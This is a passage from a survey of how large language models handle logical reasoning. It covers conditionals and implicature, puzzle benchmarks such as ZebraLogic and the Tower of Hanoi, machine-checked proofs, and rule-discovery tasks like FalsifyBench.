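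All four reasoning models scored close to +1 when told to use formal logic, but none scored close to −1 when told to use everyday judgement. The everyday instruction still shifted their scores more than the formal one did. The score of gpt-oss-20b, for example, fell by 0.66 with the everyday instruction and rose by only 0.38 with the formal one, because it started near the formal end and had little room to rise.

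Under a further instruction, models had to decide whether the two standards diverged and then use the more appropriate one. Results ranged from 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b to −0.48 for OLMo Think. Without special instructions, models are asked whether one statement "follows from" another, which could reasonably be read as a question about logic. Some of the formalist bias may therefore come from how models interpret the question.

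### How secure the labels are

The everyday labels come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, not from a large sample of people. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well individual arguments match human judgement. Without human scores, it is unclear whether −1 is a realistic target.

Even modus tollens is less widely accepted than its label suggests. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* cites research in which nearly everyone drew the conclusion of an abstract modus ponens argument, but only about 60% did so for modus tollens. About 75% committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The everyday standard in Ozeki and colleagues' test is therefore idealised.

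The label that formal logic gives to vacuously true conditionals is also open to dispute. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) reports that theorists almost universally reject the material conditional as an account of the English word "if". In one of its examples, the sentence "If this fair coin is flipped, it will land heads" has a probability of one half, but on the material account it becomes more probable as a flip becomes less likely.

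Defenders of the material conditional can reply that such sentences are true but odd to say. *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics* counters that experiments by Douven and Verbrugge asked people whether conditionals were reasonable to believe, not appropriate to say. If most theorists are right, a model that accepts the argument about Paris and flying cats has applied a textbook definition correctly but misunderstood the English.

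### Closed models and longer thinking

Ozeki and colleagues tested no closed frontier models. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several in a related experiment on "some" and "or". Listeners usually take "some guests left" to mean that not all of them did, although in formal logic "some" is compatible with "all". The researchers compared each model's answers after different amounts of thinking. More thinking made 30 of 40 open models interpret at least one of the two words more literally.

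Results for closed models were mixed. High reasoning effort made GPT-5 less likely to draw the everyday inference, by 21 percentage points for "some" and 19 for "or". GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but not about "some". Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved towards everyday readings when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", but away from them when it had three fuller options. Claude Opus 4.8 also moved towards everyday readings on the yes-or-no questions, but hardly changed on the others.

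To see when the reading changed, the researchers cut chains of thought short and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 36% of the time with no chain of thought, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after the full chain. But thinking made it 17.5 points better at interpreting indirect replies, such as "I've been so bored at work" in answer to whether someone wants a new challenge. The tendency to read literally is therefore largely specific to logical words.

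A model can also match the everyday reading from expectation alone. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified every inference from "some" to "not all" even when the researchers withheld the speaker's sentence.

### Obligation, permission and possibility

An earlier study, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), shows in more detail which forms cause trouble, though its models are now outdated. It tested GPT-4o and four other models on matching arguments about what someone must or may do and about what must or might be true.

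GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57% of the time, but always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The pattern reversed for possibility, where it scored 92% on the step from "certain" to "possible" and 75% on the step from "not possible" to "not certain".

Scalar implicature may explain part of this, since someone who takes "permitted" to mean "permitted but optional" will reject the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted". Wording such as "can choose to" made this worse. GPT-4o rejected the inference from "you must take care of your health" to "you can choose to take care of your health", and its explanation was that an obligation leaves no choice, which is a sensible reading of the English. "Can choose to" was one of five phrases for permission, so if the researchers used all five equally, this wording could affect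 at most a fifth of the questions. GPT-4o's score rose to 82% when the prompt included worked examples, which is about what it would score if it failed only the "can choose to" questions.

Negation also caused errors. GPT-4o got every modus ponens argument about obligation right, but only 67% of modus tollens arguments of the form "all Bs must C; A is not required to C; so A is not a B".

Adding examples to the prompt can easily switch a model from formal logic to everyday judgement. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the inference in Ross's paradox only 10% of the time, but it rejected it every time when the prompt included one worked example of each pattern. The example for Ross's paradox was about posting or burning a letter.

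### Rules or a textbook habit

The formalist bias may mean that reasoning models apply logical rules regardless of content. This would be the opposite of belief bias, and evidence against shallow pattern matching. For example, Qwen3-30B Thinking was asked whether "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece" follows from the premise that the Eiffel Tower is not in London. It rewrote the conditional as "not P or Q", derived it from the premise and answered "yes".

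But the term "vacuous truth" also appears in the same chain of thought. Vacuous truth and Ross's paradox are common examples in logic courses, so a model could have learned the standard answer along with the name. On this second reading, the model learned the bias from textbooks.

The uneven scores are more consistent with a habit. Standard logic rejects both free choice and scalar implicature, but among arguments about possibility, the reasoning models accepted 59% of the free choice arguments and 2.5% of the implicature arguments. Their scores under the formal instruction show that they can apply the formal standard to nearly all these arguments, but by default they apply it only to some.

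Content still affects reasoning models on other tasks too. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used Wason's selection task, in which a solver chooses which of four cards could reveal a violation of a rule. For "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right cards are "blood" and "no gloves". The larger gpt-oss model solved every problem with an obligation like this one, but only 70% of those with an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers. Qwen3-32B solved 99% and 60%. The logic is the same in both versions, though an obligation may make it clearer that the solver should look for violations.

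The smaller gpt-oss-20b also showed signs of matching cards to the words in the rule. When an obligation had the form "if P, then not Q", the model chose the Q card, which could reveal a violation, 95% of the time. When the form was "if P, then Q", the card it needed was "not Q", which the rule doesn't name, and it chose that card only 55% of the time.

Training results support the idea that the default reading is learned, but they don't point to a single cause. Kou and colleagues measured how often successive versions of OLMo 3 read "some" as "not all" when answering without thinking. The rate fell from 76% to 40% after training on written examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the original network, left the rate at 78%, so rewarding checkable answers does not by itself produce the literal reading. But in the reasoning version, later reinforcement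 learning lowered the rate further. In a Qwen model, training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised the rate from 41% to 86%.

The two readings are compatible. A model may use a particular definition of "if" or "or" out of habit and still reason correctly from it, much as a student does after a logic course. These arguments take only a step or two, so they show more about which definition a model uses than about how well it can reason from it.

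Less familiar consequences of the same definition would be a better test. For example, the material conditional also makes it valid to infer "if the match is soaked in water and struck, it will light" from "if the match is struck, it will light". Holliday and colleagues found that models from 2024 largely rejected this argument, as people do. A reasoning model that accepts the flying cats example but rejects the wet match argument has probably learned the answer to a familiar case. One that accepts both is applying a general rule for "if", though not the rule that English speakers use.

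## Long deductions, from logic puzzles to mathematical proofs

Logic puzzles and mathematical proofs can take hundreds of steps, whereas disputes about "if" and "or" concern only one. A single wrong step usually spoils the result. In 2025, reasoning models solved almost no puzzles beyond a certain size, and some researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason. Newer models have solved nearly all of one well-known set of puzzles, and in late 2026 AI systems helped produce machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures. But models released in 2026 still fail on long calculations and hard Sudokus when they can't use tools.

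### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

A zebra puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues about who lives in them. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a small example. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in three houses in a row. Their drinks are milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
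- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so he does not live in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. Eric therefore lives in the third house and the cook lives in the second. Arnold must be the cook, so Peter lives in the first house and drinks tea. Eric must be the photographer, so Peter is the gardener.

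Each step here follows directly from what the solver already knows. In harder puzzles, the solver reaches a point where no clue determines the next step. It then has to make an assumption, follow the consequences until they contradict a clue, and go back to try a different assumption, which is called backtracking.

Lin and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible arrangements, which is (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes. This gives 216 for the example and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes. The second is the number of contradictions that Z3, the logic program from the syllogism experiments, reaches while solving the puzzle. A large puzzle with informative clues may produce none.

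Experimenters can also add steps or irrelevant facts, or change only the names and the order of the clues. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) presents nine families of puzzles with explicit difficulty settings. If a model solves the easy versions but fails the hard ones, the failures can't be due to unfamiliar rules.

The ZebraLogic results are now history, since every model in the table is outdated. Only o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

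| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Over 10¹⁰ | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

o1's result is the best of three runs, which may slightly overstate its ability. Repeated attempts also helped GPT-4o, but most of the gain depended on someone else picking out the correct one. GPT-4o solved 32% of the puzzles with a single attempt. When it made 128 attempts, at least one was correct on 69% of the puzzles, but taking a majority vote raised its score to only 38%.

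This decline has almost disappeared. In the *HyperLogic* tests described earlier, three 2026 models each got at most three of 200 ZebraLogic puzzles wrong. A fifth of the puzzles in the full ZebraLogic set have more than 10¹⁰ possible arrangements. If the sample had the same share, it included 40 puzzles of that size, and each model solved at least 37 of them.

### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

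A high score could still come from memory. Researchers have tested this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from *Logic-RL* (2025), Zoey says Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

Suppose Oliver is a knight. His statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. Now suppose he is a knave. His statement is false, so exactly one of its two halves is true. "Oliver is a knight" is false, so "Zoey is a knave" must be true. Zoey is a knave either way, so she lied, and Oliver is a knight.

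In the altered version, Zoey says instead that at least one of them is a knight. Oliver's statement still implies that she is a knave, so her statement is false and both are knaves. A model that recalls the original answer will get this one wrong.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) requires an altered puzzle to look almost the same as the original and be about as hard, but have a different answer. A model gets a high memorisation score if it solves many originals and then fails on the altered versions. Some failures are expected even without memorisation, because a model that reasons soundly but makes a mistake on one puzzle in five will also fail on about a fifth of the altered ones.

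*Logic-RL* used this score to compare two kinds of training. Training a model on its own correct solutions slightly improved its accuracy on new puzzles, but its memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning led to less memorisation. The models in both studies are outdated. The recent models in the *HyperLogic* tests did similarly well on TruthQuest, a set of unaltered knights-and-knaves puzzles.

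### How small errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, this gives the earlier figure of 37% for 100 steps. The probability falls quickly as disks are added in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving k disks takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum length.

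| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99% per try, majority of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 96% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 93% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 74% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 30% |

A model with a constant error rate would therefore seem to collapse at around seven or eight disks, even though its reasoning doesn't change there. The last column shows how much it helps to try each move three times and keep the majority answer. At least two of the three tries then have to be wrong to cause an error, which happens about three times in 10,000 moves. This assumes the tries are independent. Voting won't help a model that misunderstands a rule, because it will make the same mistake every time.

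### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the best-known puzzle experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others on the Tower of Hanoi and three more puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces have to swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

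Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine. As puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

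**Output length.** Critics replied that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, 13 disks would need about 80,000. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt told models to write the full list of moves in both the chain of thought and the answer. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped everything above 12 disks. The objection doesn't explain the main result, though, because an eight-disk solution takes only a few thousand tokens and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

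*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) interprets the shorter chains of thought as a sign that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish, and so made less effort.

**Puzzles with no solution.** *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The original experiment, by Shojaee and colleagues, counted these cases as failures. They removed the cases but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake in the three-pair puzzle by about move four, yet it was almost perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi.

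pⁿ can't explain this difference unless the error rate differs greatly between the two puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but the three-pair version is the old, widely printed jealous husbands puzzle. The model may not have recognized it with the couples renamed actors and agents, which would be a sign of pattern matching. Or it may have had more trouble checking the safety rule on both banks and in the boat than following a fixed procedure for moving disks.

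**Accumulated errors.** The *Comment* also applies the pⁿ argument to tokens. With 99.99% accuracy per token, a model has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most likely token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but not accumulated errors, because a model can make mistakes at one step in a hundred without any randomness.

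*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides better evidence. Models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of the Apple researchers' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, whereas at a constant error rate it should have got about as far in both. Its error rate probably rose with the size of the puzzle.

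The *Comment* argues that a model should get credit for writing a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for any number of disks, instead of listing the moves itself. Shojaee and colleagues disagree. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. Asking for the moves is also like asking students to do an integral by hand when software could do it, since the purpose is to test whether they can work through the steps.

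They have a point about the Tower of Hanoi, but their results also show why listing moves is a poor test of understanding. When they put the solution method into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Finding the method was evidently not the main obstacle. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more detailed test in which models write each move together with the position it leads to, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good move whose result was recorded wrongly. The models can also work one move at a time, given only the current position.

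### The same kind of test in 2026

Several harder puzzle sets appeared in 2026. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), released in March, the best model solved 27% of 300 puzzles when asked directly. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as with no reasoning, even though 35% of its highest-effort requests failed before it returned an answer. In *TopoBench* (2026), also from March, GPT-5 Mini solved 71% of easy puzzles, 44% of medium ones and 24% of hard ones. It solved none of the medium puzzles in two of the six categories.

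Scores on such tests go out of date within months. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Davis, Haller and colleagues gave leading models hard Sudokus, Sudokus on a snowflake-shaped board, and 30 × 30 mazes in which they had to draw a shortest path. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 failed all 200 puzzles of each kind. In October the researchers tested newer models on 50 of each.

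| Model | Hard Sudoku | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The two rounds are not fully comparable because the snowflake puzzles came from different generators and the researchers describe the time and token limits only for October. Still, a rise from zero to 68% in six months suggests that the earlier failures didn't reflect a fixed limit. A specialised network with 800,000 parameters solved 99.999% of the same type of Sudoku, so the remaining failures are not due to the puzzles being too hard for a computer.

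*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two 2026 models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on a randomly generated problem with no familiar solution to recall. A hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Each of the rule's many terms has its own on-off switch and refers to three of 12 digits. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and all three of its digits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1.

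The model receives the terms found so far and 32 example rows, and has to find the three digits in the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that from the output, and find which three digits would explain the rest. There are 220 possible answers, so guessing almost never works.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 | Sol 5.6 running code | Opus 4.8 running code |
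|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Occasional errors on individual terms could produce a drop this steep. On average, half of the known terms have their switch on. Over 32 rows, that means evaluating about 240 terms in the first line of the table, 2,000 in the second and 4,100 in the third. A solver with a 99.85% chance of getting each term right would get all of them right 70%, 5% and 0.2% of the time. Without code, the two models together scored 80%, 3% and 0.5%.

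A further experiment with two smaller Qwen models shows that a model can have a working method and still fail to apply it without running code. After a model had solved one step by running a program, the researchers left the program in view, switched off the ability to run it, and gave the model new examples for the next step. Accuracy fell to about chance, and three rounds of revision didn't improve it.

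A model can recall a Tower of Hanoi program from a textbook, but here it had to turn an unfamiliar specification into working code. Its success suggests that it had identified the problem's logical structure, and that it failed without code because it couldn't reliably carry out thousands of small operations in text.

### Relations between nonsense words

Long chains are only one source of error. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, Ghent University, 2025) uses much shorter problems about relations between nonsense words. A typical problem states that COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM, then asks whether COR is the same as LOM. Most problem types have one to five relevant premises, sometimes with an irrelevant one added. There are 1,364 problems, each in ten versions with different words,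 for a total of 13,640.

| Relation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| More than, less than | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Before, after | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Contains, part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| I and you, here and there, now and then | 86.7% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
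| Analogy | 47.3% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| Passing on a meaning | 69.0% | 82.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

In the last type, one nonsense word gets a meaning such as "yes" or "€5", and the model has to say what another word means. Of the four models tested, only the two gpt-oss models are reasoning models. The prompt told all four to answer only "yes" or "no", so the Llama models could not write out steps, and the table partly compares answers with and without a chain of thought. The researchers did not test any closed models.

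Opposites were harder than comparisons, and a likely reason is that each "opposite" reverses the answer. Two make "the same" and three make "the opposite", so a solver that loses track of one gets the wrong result. In a chain of comparisons, such as A is more than B, B is more than C and C is more than D, every link points the same way, and the answer is the same however long the chain is. Extra premises had almost no effect on comparisons, but with opposites the gpt-oss models lost about ten points and the Llama models fell to chance. The output of Koplow and colleagues' hidden rule also depends on whether a count is odd or even.

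Some of the errors may also come from the answer key, which assumes that the opposite of an opposite is the original thing. A nonsense word could have more than one opposite, so a cautious solver would not make that inference. The gpt-oss models were 10 to 15 points more accurate when the right answer was "no", which is consistent with this explanation, but a general bias towards "no" would have the same effect.

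The low analogy scores have a similar problem. If A is more than B and B is more than C, then A is related to B as B is to C, according to the answer key. But as Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge, a model may reasonably answer that the relations differ, because A could exceed B by five and B exceed C by twenty. The gpt-oss models scored only about 50% on analogies of this type, and did much better on those about sameness and opposition.

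Changes of format lowered the reasoning models' scores only slightly. Irrelevant premises had almost no effect on most relations. Shuffling the premises lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by about five points on most types, and usually lowered the smaller gpt-oss-20b's score by less. Models had more trouble with reversals such as "if here were there and there were here", especially when the question also had an irrelevant premise or a wrong conclusion. Adults who took an earlier, much shorter test of this kind scored 80 to 90% on most relations and about 65% on analogies.

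For this test, the researchers deliberately used only combinations of relations that lead to one definite answer, but often several answers remain possible. For example, if one meeting overlaps a second and the second overlaps a third, the first may end before the third begins, or overlap it as well. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) studied such cases with spatial and temporal relations in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*. They argue that models often rely on shortcuts, which fail on problems unlike those in training.

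### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, AI systems have carried out much longer deductions than any of these. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof shows these equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

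The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results at the same time, including one for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Terence Tao (2026) explained that their method, which builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples until the ripples dominate just before the blow-up, and the process then repeats at a smaller scale. According to Tao, the arguments contain significant AI input, and the two mathematicians had spent weeks reworking them.

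In November they went further, with proofs that use no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao lists one for the Euler equations, which they wrote with Matei Coiculescu, and one for Navier–Stokes. Both involved heavy AI assistance.

These proofs have versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, highlights the Lean proof that OpenAI released with its result. Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions and earlier steps, so an accepted proof is a valid deduction. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

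A checked proof of a new theorem is also strong evidence against simple memorisation, because there was no proof to memorise. The model may have reused known methods, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them in a way nobody had published.

### What search and checking contribute

The proof is much weaker evidence of how reliably a model reasons. *Live Science* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution, and the finished proof does not show their failed attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 10,000 attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that probability is over 99.99%. Without a checker, any correct answers would be hidden among thousands of wrong ones, much like GPT-4o's correct zebra solutions.

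Checking also stops errors from compounding. Suppose a proof has 100 parts and a model gets each one right on 10% of its attempts. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If it can check each part and retry only those that fail, it needs about 1,000 attempts at individual parts on average.

But a checker can only select from what a model proposes. The number of possible proofs grows so fast with length that random attempts would never produce a long one, so the model's proposals must be far better than chance. The model also has to divide the problem into true and useful parts, which the calculation assumes it has done. A machine-checked proof thus shows that a system of models, people and software can carry out very long deductions, but not how often one model would get a hundred steps right on its own. In October 2026, a month after OpenAI's proof, GPT-6 Astra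 still failed on 16 of the 50 hard Sudokus.

A proof can be valid without anyone understanding it. Tao orders the November results by how "digested" they are, with the human-readable Euler proof first. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede discuss whether mathematics is about to be "solved" the way many people think chess and Go have been. They also note the debate over how much people and machines each contributed to the Navier–Stokes result.

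### Tasks without a checker

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

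In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Models' habit of relying on first attempts could contribute to this gap. A bad first attempt does little harm in mathematics, because a checker rejects it and the model tries again, but a research report has no such checker. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards probably widens the gap because it favours checkable tasks.

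However, Epoch's tasks differ from proofs in other ways besides lacking a checker. They require judgement about what matters to a particular reader and mix deduction with the other kinds of inference, so a model could deduce perfectly and still write a poor report.

### Where long deductions go wrong

Search is now a more important source of error than unfamiliar rules. In many of the Sudoku failures in Davis and colleagues' October tests, the model gave no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of its 100,000 tokens on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed. GPT-6.1 Sol returned more wrong answers, and 12 of them broke the basic rule against repeating a digit in a row, column or box. Repeated digits are easy to find in a finished grid, so those errors suggest that the model didn't check its answer or had given up the search.

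The researchers' own specialised network did much better when it could backtrack. On snowflake puzzles larger than those it had trained on, it solved 99.4% when it could guess, detect contradictions and start again, but 78.9% when it had to fill in the whole board at once. On puzzles that needed at least eight guesses, it solved 63.2% without backtracking. Language models work differently, but they left out valid cases in the *HyperLogic* tests, which suggests a related weakness.

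Some apparent errors of deduction are formatting errors. In the mazes, each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. Even if all of these grids were counted as correct, no model would have solved more than 62% of the mazes. The most common error was an error of deduction, a path to the goal that was longer than necessary. No single step in such a path looks wrong, so a solver has to compare routes across the whole maze to avoid it.

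The evidence on whether irrelevant premises hurt performance is mixed. Adding one did little harm to the reasoning models in the Ghent tests, but irrelevant premises clearly hurt Gemini 3 Flash on translated syllogisms. Negation causes trouble mainly when there is a lot of it, as in chains of opposites, or when the wording is awkward, as with the double negatives in the syllogism competition. Neither irrelevant premises nor negation seems to keep a strong model from solving a short problem.

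Altered versions of familiar puzzles are the clearest test of whether models rely on pattern matching, but the results come from older models. The test is easier to interpret with current models, which solve the standard knights-and-knaves puzzles almost perfectly. A large drop in accuracy on equally hard altered puzzles would be strong evidence of memorisation, because occasional slips would explain very little of it.

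## Experiments in discovering hidden rules

A rule inferred from examples can fit all of them and still be wrong, and no program can verify it the way one can check each step of a proof. A solver therefore also has to look for cases that would expose a mistake. The best models of late 2026 do this very well in small artificial worlds, and one has scored 100% on a set of games whose rules the player must discover by playing. Older models often tested their guesses badly, and many of the rules they inferred from grid puzzles depended on accidental features of the examples.

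### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule the numbers followed. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "rising numbers", but participants tended to form hypotheses that were too specific, such as "even numbers rising by two".

| Proposed triple | Fits "even numbers rising by two" | Wason's answer | Effect on the hypothesis |
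|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes | Refutes it |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | None |

If the hidden rule is "any three rising numbers", someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always hear "yes", because those triples fit both rules. They will therefore become more confident in the wrong rule.

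Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's hypothesis can be a good strategy, as Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi explain in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026). Psychologists had called this habit confirmation bias and treated it as irrational. Let H be the set of cases that fit the hypothesis and R the set that fit the true rule. A positive test is a case from H, and a negative test is a case from outside H. How H and R overlap determines which kind of test can refute the hypothesis.

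| Hypothesis, when the rule is "rising numbers" | Relation | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | H is narrower than R | Negative only |
| Any three numbers | H is broader than R | Positive only |
| Three even numbers | H and R partly overlap | Either |

A solver needs a hypothesis to know which number triples are worth trying, since a triple is informative only if its result could contradict the hypothesis. Testing can't prove the final answer, because "rising numbers" and "rising numbers below a billion" give the same result for nearly every triple anyone would propose. The only reason to choose the first is a preference for simple rules.

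### Hidden categories

A model has probably read about Wason's puzzle and could recall the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore built FalsifyBench, a version that uses categories of things instead of numbers. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis". All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is the broader category "animal". The player has 20 turns. On each turn, it either proposes three new items and states its current hypothesis, or guesses the rule. A wrong guess uses up a turn but doesn't end the game if turns remain.

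Twelve models played the same 100 games. The table gives results for seven of them, none of which is among the current leaders.

| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68% |
| GLM-5 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (run without reasoning) | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 12% |

The best reasoning models scored well above DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest-scoring non-reasoning model. But two small reasoning models scored below every non-reasoning model, so a long chain of thought didn't make up for a weak underlying model.

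Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that no model came close to optimal play. They don't calculate the win rate of optimal play, but it should be near 100%. In half the games, the starting items come from a category at most four levels below the target. A player that guessed this category and then moved up one level at a time would win these games within five guesses, without running any tests. Few players could follow WordNet's levels exactly, but 20 turns allow for many extra guesses.

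### Falsification and success

Models that ran more positive tests won fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 27% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 82%. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games. For a typical language model, and with no detected errors in the feedback, it gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.96 − 4.15c

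where p is the chance of winning and c is the share of tests that are positive. The chance of winning is 88% for a player that runs only negative tests, 47% for one that runs equal numbers of each, and 10% for one that runs only positive tests.

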